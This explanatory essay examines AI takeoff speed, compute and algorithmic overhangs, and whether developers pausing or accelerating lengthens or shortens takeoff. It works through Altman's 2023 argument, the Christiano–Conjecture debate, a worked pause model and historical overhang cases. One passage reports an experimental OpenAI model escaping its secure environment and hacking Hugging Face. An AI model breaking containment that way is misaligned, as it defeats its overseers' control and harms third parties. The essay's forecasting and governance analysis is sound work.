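# Timing frontier AI development to influence the speed of takeoff

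## What is takeoff speed, and how could a developer's timing change it?

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating much of AI research to outperforming top human experts at nearly all cognitive work. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI capabilities rise during that period, which could last months or less (a fast takeoff) or years (a slow takeoff). Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, decide when to build a stronger model, which abilities to develop first, and when to hold back. These decisions may change how long takeoff lasts, but researchers disagree about whether they would lengthen or shorten it, and by how much.

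A company can get a more capable model by using more compute, meaning chips and the processing they supply, or by finding methods that yield more capability from the same compute, which is called algorithmic progress. Compute and methods have both advanced quickly. The economist Li Gan (2026) writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

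Takeoff comes from a feedback loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. Much of AI research is software engineering, so a model that programs well speeds up the search for better methods. Developers use those methods to build a stronger model, which speeds up the search again.

### Three milestones

Forecasters need defined milestones to measure the period. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, includes three relevant ones in its mathematical *AI Futures Model* (2025).

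The Automated Coder is AI that can do all of a leading AI company's programming. In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project said a company has an Automated Coder once it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Human researchers are still needed at that point to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, a skill the group calls research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher also matches the best human researcher in research taste, which leaves human researchers with nothing to add. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including those outside AI research. On this scale, takeoff runs from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

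AI progresses quickly from Automated Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher if it is already good at choosing experiments when it masters coding, and slowly if there is too little compute to run them. After that, the pace depends on whether AI's skill at choosing experiments improves faster than good ideas get harder to find. If it does, each doubling of capability can take less time than the one before.

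### Dates and intervals

"Timelines" is the usual word for how long it will be until a given level of AI arrives. People often run timelines and takeoff speed together, but they are separate quantities, as some invented dates show:

| History | Automated Coder | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Length of takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradual | January 2028 | January 2032 | 4 years |
| Sudden | January 2031 | January 2032 | 1 year |
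| Postponed | January 2031 | January 2035 | 4 years |

The gradual and sudden histories end in the same month. In the gradual history, people have four years to deal with AI that can do a company's programming before it outclasses every expert, compared with one year in the sudden history. In the postponed history, everything happens three years later, but takeoff is no slower.

Suppose a developer on course for the gradual history stops for three years just before the Automated Coder. It might get the postponed history, or something closer to the sudden one if chips and ideas accumulate during the halt and then all come into use at once. An overhang is a stock of unused compute, methods or investment that someone could quickly put to use, producing a jump in capability. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* likens idle compute to dry tinder that could feed a very fast takeoff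 if an international agreement to slow down collapsed.

Forecasts of timelines and takeoff speed can also change separately. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. That change in timelines does not by itself imply a longer or shorter takeoff. The dates are also uncertain. The original AI Futures Model extrapolated from the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, which the evaluation nonprofit METR tracks. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes that model because a single assumption, about whether each doubling of task length comes more easily than the last, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

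In the AI Futures Project's simulations, early arrival and fast takeoff are correlated, because if automation speeds up research a lot, it does so both before and after the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo doubted this result, on the grounds that a late takeoff would have vast amounts of accumulated compute to draw on. Tom Davidson, who modeled takeoff in 2023 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described the opposite pattern. He argued in the full *Takeoff speeds report* that, for a given difficulty of training human-level AI, a faster takeoff goes with a later arrival, because the weaker systems that come first do less to help develop it.

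These patterns are compatible because the simulations vary the difficulty of the problem, while Davidson's comparison holds it fixed. But neither shows what happens when a developer deliberately waits. Waiting changes the date but not the problem's difficulty, so a correlation across simulations that vary the difficulty is weak evidence about the effect of waiting.

### Why the length of the period matters

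The case for caring about the interval is that some useful work can only be done while dangerous systems exist but are not yet overwhelming. According to Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, a faster takeoff would leave less time to notice and respond to warning shots (clear evidence of danger that comes before the point of no return). It would also leave less time for safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones in structure and behavior but cannot yet cause a catastrophe. And progress would have less time to spread, which raises the chance that a single company or country gains a decisive advantage.

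In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two with today's models would greatly reduce the risk. Laws and institutions need time as well. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in July 2026 that developers may have to pace AI so that society can harden itself against new capabilities, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

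A longer takeoff is not necessarily safer, though. Gan points out that extra months help only if safety research during that time improves protection, and nobody has measured how much it does. Each additional month with a dangerous model in operation also carries some risk. The effect of extra time therefore depends on where in the sequence it falls and how people use it.

### Gradual progress can still be fast

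Older writing often contrasts a "slow takeoff", in which AI improves step by step, with a "fast takeoff", in which a single insight makes it jump past human level. This usage confuses smoothness with speed. Progress is continuous if it has no jumps, but it can still be fast. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in a discussion of Davidson's work, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where points a millimeter apart differ very little in height but the slope is still very steep.

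The old labels "slow" and "fast" are backwards in one respect. AI is further along in the "slow" story at each date before the supposed jump, because early AI systems already help with research. The *Takeoff speeds report* quotes a definition that allows for this from Paul Christiano, a researcher who expected gradual progress. Under his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. This would be slow only by comparison, since growth at either rate would be far outside modern experience.

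Economic output is also an imperfect measure of takeoff speed, because regulation or a lack of physical equipment can delay the use of AI even while its abilities are improving rapidly. Davidson therefore separates takeoff in capabilities, which the milestones above describe, from takeoff in impact, and warns that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities do.

### How long might takeoff last?

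Davidson's 2023 estimate for Open Philanthropy used a different start and finish. It measured the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, counting each task by its economic value in 2020. (Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had used "takeoff" for a later interval, from human-level AI to superintelligence.)

The method divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how much developers must increase effective compute (physical compute multiplied by software quality) to get from the 20 percent AI to the 100 percent AI. Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. Human investment alone would raise effective compute by about half an order of magnitude a year, so the transition would take eight years. Modeling the bottlenecks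 in investment more fully lengthened that to about twelve years, and including AI's help with the research shortened it to about five. When Davidson ran the model many times with uncertain inputs drawn at random, the median was about three years, with a 10 percent chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10 percent chance of more than 12.5. Davidson guessed that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within another year.

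With Davidson's settings, the model put human-level AI in the early 2040s, which now looks too late. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and according to the AI Futures Project, the same model with updated inputs gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. This update changes the estimated arrival date but does not test the three-year interval.

The newer estimates measure takeoff from the Automated Coder. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence, which the group places well beyond Top-Expert-Dominating AI, would follow the Automated Coder within one year, and a 60 percent chance that it would follow within three. The group's forecasting model alone had produced 26 and 43 percent. Lifland raised the figures mainly because the model leaves out automated chip design, chip production and wider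 economic automation. In the group's August 2026 update, very fast takeoffs became less likely because the simulations now included the delay between finding a better algorithm and finishing training a model with it. The group's forecasts now assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so they describe the path that a deliberate slowdown would change.

A figure of 1.5 years from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI also appears in recent work, including Gan's model. It comes from an illustrative example in the AI Futures Project's regulatory proposals, where the group said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed. Kokotajlo wrote in the December 2025 release that the group's model deserves less trust on takeoff than on timelines, because people understand AI-driven acceleration of research very poorly and have given it very little attention. Anything from a few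 months to several years seems plausible.

### What a developer can choose

A developer that advances the frontier sooner lengthens takeoff only if this brings the Automated Coder forward by more than it does Top-Expert-Dominating AI. For example, if the Automated Coder comes twelve months early and Top-Expert-Dominating AI comes eight months early, takeoff is four months longer but ends eight months sooner.

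A developer can instead hold back, and the effect depends greatly on the stage at which it does so. The AI Futures Project expects that slowing down early would mostly delay the Automated Coder and would lengthen takeoff by less. Holding back after the Automated Coder adds time to takeoff itself. Parekh (2026) reports a small real example in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, where Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January.

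The remaining choice is which abilities to build first. If a company developed coding skill early and research taste late, it would reach the Automated Coder with much of its progress in research taste still to come. It is unclear how far developers can advance one without the other. The AI Futures Project assumes in its simulations that the two tend to improve together. Its August 2026 update cites preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 already matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

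Competition limits how much a developer can use timing to influence takeoff speed. A developer's or country's lead is the number of months it is ahead of its closest rival, and slowing down alone reduces that lead. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at roughly four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much Chinese progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and adopting American algorithms.

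The question became practical in 2026, as AI did more of the work of building its successors. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Altman endorsed Amodei's call to slow capability gains, as Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. By December, senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, including Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, were publicly comparing measurements that shared limits could be based on.

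## Why have some people argued that faster progress now makes takeoff slower later?

AI progress depends on several inputs, and some take much longer to increase than others. A company can improve its software in weeks, while a new chip factory takes years. Some people argue that if developers use up the quick gains early, only the slow ones will remain when AI becomes dangerous, so progress from then on will be slower.

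Sam Altman published the best-known version of this argument in February 2023, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The essay defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.

### Altman's case for short timelines

Sam Altman sorted possible futures into four groups, by whether timelines are short or long and whether takeoff is slow or fast, in a passage that readers of the forum LessWrong criticized in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought "the safest quadrant" was short timelines with a slow takeoff. He wanted AGI soon because shorter timelines "seem more amenable to coordination" and would probably make takeoff slower, since there would be "less of a compute overhang". A slower takeoff would give people more time to adapt and to solve the safety problem by experiment.

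Altman did not explain the point about compute at length. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander (2023) guessed at the full argument, though he doubted it. Suppose people could probably cope with an AI with an IQ of 200, but not one with an IQ of 1000. They would want as long as possible between the two, because the first would be dangerous enough for them to learn from and might even help with the research. If human researchers have already found most of the good algorithms when the first one arrives, reaching the second will take far bigger computers, which are slow to build and hard to hide. If they have not, the IQ 200 system could find the missing algorithms itself and improve quickly on its existing hardware.

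The coordination argument depends on who was building AI in 2023. That year, two outside writers tried to make the strongest case for OpenAI's strategy, without fully accepting it themselves. They observed that there were only a handful of frontier developers, all of them Western, and that most took the risks of AI seriously. Training also needed so much compute that everyone could see who was doing it. The writers thought that all of this might change with time, which would make it harder for developers to agree to slow down.

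The same writers conceded that long timelines with an equally slow takeoff would be even safer. They claimed only that a slow takeoff is more likely if AI comes soon. So their argument gives no reason to speed up AI development if a slow takeoff can be achieved some other way.

One LessWrong reader was puzzled by Altman's remark about overhang. If AGI came within a few years, developers would have spent far less on compute than they could, which seemed to leave a large unused reserve. Another reader replied that Altman probably had a delay in mind. If everyone stopped work on AGI for ten years while chips kept improving, AGI might then run on a small cluster or even a laptop. "Long timelines" can mean either ten years of steady work or ten years of waiting followed by a rush, and Altman's argument is much stronger against waiting than against steady work.

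In the essay, Altman also expected that developers would need to coordinate "to slow down at critical junctures". In May 2023 he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. The extra time late in the process was therefore supposed to come partly from a shortage of compute, which would force everyone to slow down, and partly from companies choosing to slow down.

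### Releasing AI step by step

Altman had a separate argument for releasing models as they improve. In the essay, OpenAI said it wanted to deploy successively more powerful systems so that people, policymakers and institutions could experience them, adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes were fairly low. It said it would also learn from each release and face fewer situations in which it had only one chance to get things right. Altman told TIME in May 2023 that society could adapt because people are "much smarter and savvier than a lot of the so-called experts think". According to the magazine, OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4 because of this belief.

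This is a good argument against building powerful AI in secret and then releasing it all at once, but a poor one for building AI sooner. As Alexander pointed out, a company that cared mainly about adaptation would hold back each new model until society had adjusted to the last one and safety researchers had learned what they could from it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander thought nobody could believe that society had even partly adapted to any of these.

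Releases can also undermine the coordination Altman hoped for. An early reply to *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* granted that short timelines might help companies coordinate, but only if they were really trying to. The writer had the impression that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race, which would mean OpenAI had both shortened timelines and made coordination harder.

### Christiano's half-year

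Paul Christiano, in a 2023 comment on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, called it "a really strong bet" that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later. He suggested, as a plausible figure, that making AI look one year better now would bring the end date forward by only half a year. Investors still have to scale up their spending, engineers have to improve chips, newcomers have to learn the field and companies have to build products. Better AI speeds up all of these, but by less than a year.

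Suppose, for example, that AI is on course to reach a useful but fairly safe level in January 2028 and a dangerous level in January 2032. A push to develop AI faster brings the first date forward by a year, to January 2027, and the second to July 2031. People then have four and a half years between the two levels instead of four, but the dangerous level still arrives six months sooner.

That trade is worthwhile only if a later year is worth more than 1/r earlier years, where r is the fraction of the lost year that is regained later. With Christiano's half-year, r is 0.5, so a later year must be worth more than twice as much as an earlier one.

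| Part of the lost year that comes back | A later year must be worth more than |
| --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1.1 earlier years |
| 0.5 | 2 earlier years |
| 0.25 | 4 earlier years |
| 0 | No value is high enough |

The table covers most of the range Christiano considered reasonable. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (July 2023), he again guessed 0.5, this time specifically for improvements to AI agents, and was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9.

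The extra time also has to appear, and people have to use it well. Alexander doubted that companies that had raced for years would start behaving responsibly once the stakes rose, or that governments would respond sensibly to a crisis. If there is only an even chance of getting any benefit from the later half-year, its expected value is a quarter of a year, so a later year has to be worth more than four earlier ones for faster progress now to be worthwhile.

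Christiano thought extra time would be much more valuable later. He guessed that an extra day with very powerful AI would be about twice as good as a day in 2023, and in many cases much better, because researchers could study real failures in systems close to the dangerous ones. For policy, he thought one day in 2023 was already far better than two days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times.

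Christiano's clearest examples of the mechanism involve hardware. If AI companies bought every available chip in 2023, they could train bigger models the next year and progress would jump. To scale up again, they would need TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, to make more chips, and after that they would need new factories. Christiano also imagined that people had trained GPT-4 in 2012, for $250 million, on a larger number of worse computers. He thought the world would have been safer because spending could not have grown much further, AI would already have been using far more of the world's hardware, and an intelligence explosion, the runaway form of recursive self-improvement, might have gone several times more slowly.

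Even so, Christiano said in the comment on Conjecture's post that faster progress had probably switched from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. By 2023 he considered it probably harmful, though less so than it would seem to someone who ignored the time regained later. He also thought OpenAI was probably bad on balance for existential safety. One of his reasons was that society had begun to invest heavily in understanding the AI it already had, which makes it worse to lose time now. He allowed that he might later decide he was wrong if useful safety work turned out to have started only with later systems.

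### Conjecture's replies

Conjecture's February 15, 2023 post quotes an earlier statement of Christiano's view. It mainly replied that nobody can use up an overhang without discovering new capabilities, so the supposed solution is the same as the problem. Conjecture's example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets better answers by having a model reason in steps. People around the game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it spread, and Conjecture argued that this delay had slowed progress drastically. Christiano thought instead that the technique spread when models became good enough to benefit from it, and that the delay had almost no effect on timelines.

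The first part of the reply is true, but it doesn't refute Christiano, who agreed that closing an overhang brings capabilities forward. The disagreement is over how much of the time lost this way is regained through slower progress later.

Conjecture made a stronger claim, that a small early push does outsized damage because progress compounds. Its post illustrates this with a graph of two exponential curves, in which the higher one reaches lethal AI years before the other. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who had worked at DeepMind, objected that the "small" push in the graph equaled a third to a half of the time remaining.

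Shah also pointed out that when capability grows exponentially, compounding doesn't increase the time saved by an early advance. Suppose capability doubles every year. A discovery that doubles it overnight brings every later threshold forward by one year, whether the threshold is two years away or twenty, even though the absolute gap in capability keeps widening. Conjecture replied that if a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion, that money grows to about $12 billion after ten years at 20 percent a year. But if all AI investment grows at 20 percent, the extra money remains the same fraction of the total and doesn't bring the deadline any further forward.

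A pure exponential doesn't support Christiano either. On that curve, a push that advances progress by a year makes all later progress arrive a year sooner, with no slowdown to make up the lost time. Christiano's argument requires growth to slow after the push because other inputs have not caught up, while Conjecture's requires growth to speed up, perhaps because impressive results draw in money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. A researcher from the forecasting group AI Impacts reported in the same discussion that, in a very preliminary look at AI and other technologies, large advances seemed not to affect the proportional rate of progress afterward.

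Conjecture had two further objections that do not depend on the shape of the curve. The first was that nobody knew which capabilities were safe in which models, so each advance was a gamble, and a riskier one than the last. The second was that a single group can speed AI up without anyone else's consent, so the most optimistic group tends to decide for everyone. Conjecture concluded that accelerating AI should require an overwhelming case, especially when people already gain money and prestige by finding one. Shah wanted an argument for that higher burden of proof.

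### The trouble with building more chips

In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion to make AI chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2024), in *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, said this was hard to reconcile with the previous year's essay. If scarce compute keeps takeoff slow, adding compute brings AGI closer and also speeds up the takeoff that follows. Lovely did not expect Altman to get the money, but calculated that even 1 percent of it would nearly double a year's spending on chipmaking equipment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in a reader's comment on Lovely's article, thought the plan invalidated "the entire justification for OpenAI's strategy".

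A footnote in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* helps explain why chips are different. Christiano noted that the fraction of time that comes back must average zero across all kinds of progress, because speeding up everything by a day brings the end forward by a day. If some kinds of progress give time back, others must lose extra time. He thought the fraction was probably above zero for software but was "well below 0" for more or better compute. On this view, pushing AI ahead by a day through extra chip production brings the end forward by more than a day. Buying existing chips uses up slack, as in his 2023 example, whereas building factories creates more of it.

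Some people defended Altman in the LessWrong discussion of *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*. They argued that new chips would be used immediately, leaving no idle stock for an AI to seize, and that developers would get feedback as they scaled up. One of them expected the new hardware to be too specialized to run a very different and much more powerful system.

A critic replied with two thought experiments. If the next century of technical progress happened overnight, takeoff would last a day, so speeding everything up cannot make takeoff slower. If every human hibernated for twenty years and then carried on as before, takeoff would last just as long as without the break, so delay alone cannot make it faster. To lengthen takeoff by moving faster, a developer has to speed up everything except some bottleneck that will hold AI back later. Most people who made the overhang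 argument thought chips were a large part of that bottleneck. Altman's defenders didn't identify another bottleneck, and to that extent the charge of inconsistency seems right.

### How the premises have held up

Compute has not stayed scarce in the way the argument needed. Lovely later added that OpenAI secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. In April 2026, according to Newswav's *OpenAI outlines plans to create superhuman AI*, Altman's new statement of the company's principles included building huge amounts of AI infrastructure. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* said that language models are what pays for the build-up of compute. In the original argument, early progress would outrun the chip supply and then have to wait for it, but investors responded to that progress by expanding the supply. Some of that expansion would have happened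 anyway, so it is hard to say how much of Christiano's half-year is left, but the effect reduces it.

AI companies have shown more agreement about pacing than they did in 2023. In September 2026, Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk all called for it, as Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’* reported. But coordination also looks harder in one respect, because the frontier is less dominated by Western companies than it was, with Chinese developers only months behind. Altman said the US government would have to help with international coordination. American companies also have little trust in one another. OpenAI complained in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

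Gradual release also does nothing about a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026 Altman described how an experimental OpenAI model had escaped its secure computing environment and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face. Samaa TV's *Sam Altman says AI progress may need to slow for public safety* reports that he called it the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally". Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that by September he was saying the industry's older safety frameworks had focused too much on finished models. OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe, before training runs that it expects to raise capability substantially. Altman still wants society to have time to adapt, but he now proposes slowing development to provide it.

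The premise that later time is worth more has held up best. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, which is close to what Christiano thought he might one day conclude. But the alignment researchers Alexander consulted in 2023 said they already had plenty of work to do on existing models, and one thought the arguments for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing to experiment on.

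The second half of Altman's 2023 plan was to slow down when it mattered. OpenAI said it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at a "real competitive cost". *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic, besides delaying its next model, will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These steps fit the plan, but the delays announced so far come to weeks. Meanwhile, both companies have kept releasing more advanced models, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

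## Does holding back create an overhang that is released later?

Whether a pause leads to a faster takeoff depends partly on which kind of overhang builds up during it. A compute overhang is a stock of chips that developers could use to improve their models but don't. It is the quickest to release, because the chips are already in data centers. An algorithmic overhang consists of better methods that nobody has yet applied to a frontier model, or that researchers could find quickly if they started looking. An investment overhang is the gap between what people spend on AI and what they would be willing to spend. It takes the longest to release, because someone first has to turn the money into chips and buildings.

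Different limits produce different overhangs. If a government caps the size of training runs, chips become available for other work while methods keep improving. If it bans research on better methods but lets companies keep buying chips, chips accumulate and so do the better methods left to discover. A company that delays one training run by six weeks, as Anthropic has done, adds little to any overhang.

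### Catching up or resuming

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes two simple models of what happens when a leading developer stops making its training runs bigger and later starts again. In the catch-up model, AI follows an underlying path, and the developer soon returns to where it would have been without the pause. In the resume model, progress restarts at its old rate, so a one-year pause makes every later system a year late. Stein-Perlman thinks the real outcome would fall between the two, but doesn't know where.

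Suppose someone in 2018 had trained a model with as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. If that model would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, capability comes mostly from compute, and a developer that pauses for five years while chips accumulate can catch up with one big training run. If it would have been much worse, the developer also needs five years of know-how, and will resume from roughly where it stopped unless someone has kept working on methods during the pause.

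Stein-Perlman also asks whether a developer in 2023 could have jumped to a training run of 10^28 operations without wasting most of the compute. If so, developers who held back would be more likely to catch up later. But engineers learn from each run, and a run of that size should go better if the developer did one a tenth as large the year before.

A pause also weakens other drivers of progress. AI products bring in revenue for more chips, attract researchers and generate data, and AI tools speed up research. A company that pauses for a year misses a year of these feedback loops, so it is less likely to catch up fully.

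An overhang matters only if the limit ends or someone can evade it. The danger comes when the limit ends suddenly, which could happen if it has a fixed expiry date, a court strikes it down, or a government drops it in alarm at a foreign rival. If the government raises the limit in steps, developers use up the overhang gradually. Stein-Perlman therefore advises anyone designing a limit on training compute to think about what comes after it.

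### A twelve-month pause, worked through

Gan's model of takeoff makes it possible to calculate how much of the time lost to a pause a developer would regain. In its main scenario, a lab's total compute doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of the compute the lab gives to research, so four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. Stronger models speed up research further. With half its compute on research, the lab gets from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI in 18 months.

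Compute quadruples in a year, so the growth in compute alone doubles research speed every 12 months. Count months from the Automated Coder, and call the speed at month 0 one unit. At month t it is 2^(t/12). Adding up the research between month a and month b gives an amount proportional to 2^(b/12) − 2^(a/12). At full speed, takeoff therefore requires

2^(18/12) − 2^(0/12) = 2.83 − 1 = 1.83.

The boost from stronger models depends on how capable the current model is, not on the date, so a lab that starts later still has to get through the same total of 1.83.

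Now suppose the lab pauses for 12 months at the very start while its compute keeps growing. It restarts with four times as many chips and works twice as fast. If it gives research the usual half of its compute, it finishes in month T, where

2^(T/12) − 2^(12/12) = 1.83.

So 2^(T/12) is 3.83, and T is about 23.2 months. Takeoff lasts 11.2 months after the restart instead of 18, and the 12-month pause delays the end by only 5.2 months.

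With complete catch-up, the lab would have finished on its original date, in month 18. With none, it would have finished in month 30. It actually regains a little over half of the lost time. The speed-up is greatest at the restart, when the lab works twice as fast as it would have at the same capability without a pause. Near the end it is only about 35 percent faster, because the lab would have had much more compute by that stage anyway. The upper half of the model's capability scale, which takes 2.9 months at full speed, takes 2.1 months after the pause. (In Gan's scenario, the shorter time spent with dangerous models can also lower the risk.)

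The same arithmetic works for pauses of other lengths:

| Pause at the start | Takeoff after the restart | Delay to the end of takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18 months | None |
| 6 months | 14.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

A longer pause delays the end of takeoff by a larger fraction of the pause's length, but it also shortens takeoff. A three-year pause delays the end by nearly 22 months and leaves a takeoff of less than four months.

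The lab can avoid this squeeze if it gives research a smaller share of its compute when it restarts. After a pause of τ months, total compute has grown by a factor of 2^(τ/6). Suppose the lab divides its usual research share by that same factor. Then u months after the restart, it is using exactly as much compute for research as it would have used u months into a takeoff with no pause. Gan calls this the replay identity:

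x₀ × 2^(−τ/6) × K(τ + u) = x₀ × K(u),

where K is the lab's total compute and x₀ is its usual research share. After a 12-month pause the factor is four, so the research share falls from one half to one eighth. The lab then repeats the original takeoff month by month. It takes 18 months again, every milestone comes exactly 12 months late, and the end comes in month 30. The other seven eighths of the compute are free for safety research or customers.

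Research compute still grows on its old schedule during a replay. If a regulator froze that compute at its month-0 level, takeoff would last almost 32 months.

In this model, a stock of chips makes takeoff steeper only if the lab uses the chips for capability research. The lab can choose not to, though with rivals close behind it would be tempted to use them all. Gan assumes that the lab follows the rule.

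### Would the chips keep arriving?

The calculation also assumes that a pause doesn't affect how fast compute grows. If the lab's compute stopped growing during the pause, the lab would restart with the same chips, and takeoff would still last the full 18 months. If compute doubled once during the year instead of twice, takeoff would last 14.4 months after the restart.

The research group Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of waiting for compute between planning a new AI model and deploying it.

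| What a developer has to do | Investment in compute | Waiting time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

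These delays make a sudden release of an investment overhang unlikely. Investors who had saved hundreds of billions of dollars during a pause would still have to wait years for most of what they ordered. Epoch AI also expected them to increase spending about tenfold at a time and check the returns before going further, because a failed thousandfold increase would be ruinous.

Long waiting times have the opposite effect on a compute overhang. A data center due to open in the next 12 months is already under construction, and its owner will probably finish it whether or not a developer pauses. Gan's assumption is therefore fairly safe for a one-year pause, but much less safe for a five-year pause, which would give companies time to cancel orders and chipmakers time to cut back on new factories.

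The assumed growth rate may be too high, however. Doubling every six months is the trend for training compute, but Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's total compute grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year, which means doubling in a little over ten months. At that rate, if takeoff at full speed would still take 18 months, takeoff after the 12-month pause lasts 13.2 months and ends 7.2 months later than it would have without the pause, so the lab regains less than half of the pause.

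Training compute could grow faster than the stock of chips because developers were giving training a larger share of them. Epoch AI thought this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two. The chips that serve customers are also a compute overhang, even without a pause, because a developer can always move them to training.

Some of these forecasts may have overestimated the delays. Epoch AI expected them to push a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035, which looks late given the size of OpenAI's 2025 compute deals. Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, although a project of that size normally takes a year or two.

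### Pauses in other technologies

If overhangs were common, the history of technology should contain some. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs from two collections of data on technological progress and found no good example. He was looking for cases in which something external, such as a war or a law, halted a technology while one of its main inputs kept improving, and the technology then quickly returned to its old trend.

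The case closest to an overhang was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it didn't rise much until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car took the record, which then rose very quickly for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend before another pause. Few people put serious money into the record, so someone might have fitted a jet engine to a car much sooner if more had been at stake.

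Other candidates were weaker. The capacity of optical cables stalled and then jumped back to its trend, but the cause was technical, because one new generation of cable needed three inventions at once. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper to make, although Heninger could not find data on production costs. The US navy between the world wars came up as another partial case in a discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, but no other great power's navy showed the same pattern, and the size of a navy depends mostly on international politics.

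Even enthusiasts for nuclear power expect little catch-up from loosening its safety rules. Reactors became steadily cheaper to build in the 1960s, until stricter rules reversed the trend. Supporters say that looser rules could cut costs tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s, but nobody predicts the millionfold fall that would bring costs to where they would be if the 1960s trend had continued.

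Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974 American scientists suspended experiments with recombinant DNA, and they resumed them the next year under strict guidelines. A ban also discourages investors and students, who may not come back. And it reduces demand for the technology's inputs, which can slow their improvement. This matters for AI because AI companies are among the biggest buyers of advanced chips. Jet engines, by contrast, would have improved just as fast without demand from car racing.

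This is good evidence against assuming that AI would catch up fully after a ban of several years, but weaker evidence about the short pauses that developers are discussing now. A company that stops training for three months keeps its staff, customers and chip orders, so most of Heninger's reasons don't apply. The several hundred graphs are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because only those with a pause imposed from outside can test the idea, and Heninger discusses just a handful of them.

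### Progress without more compute

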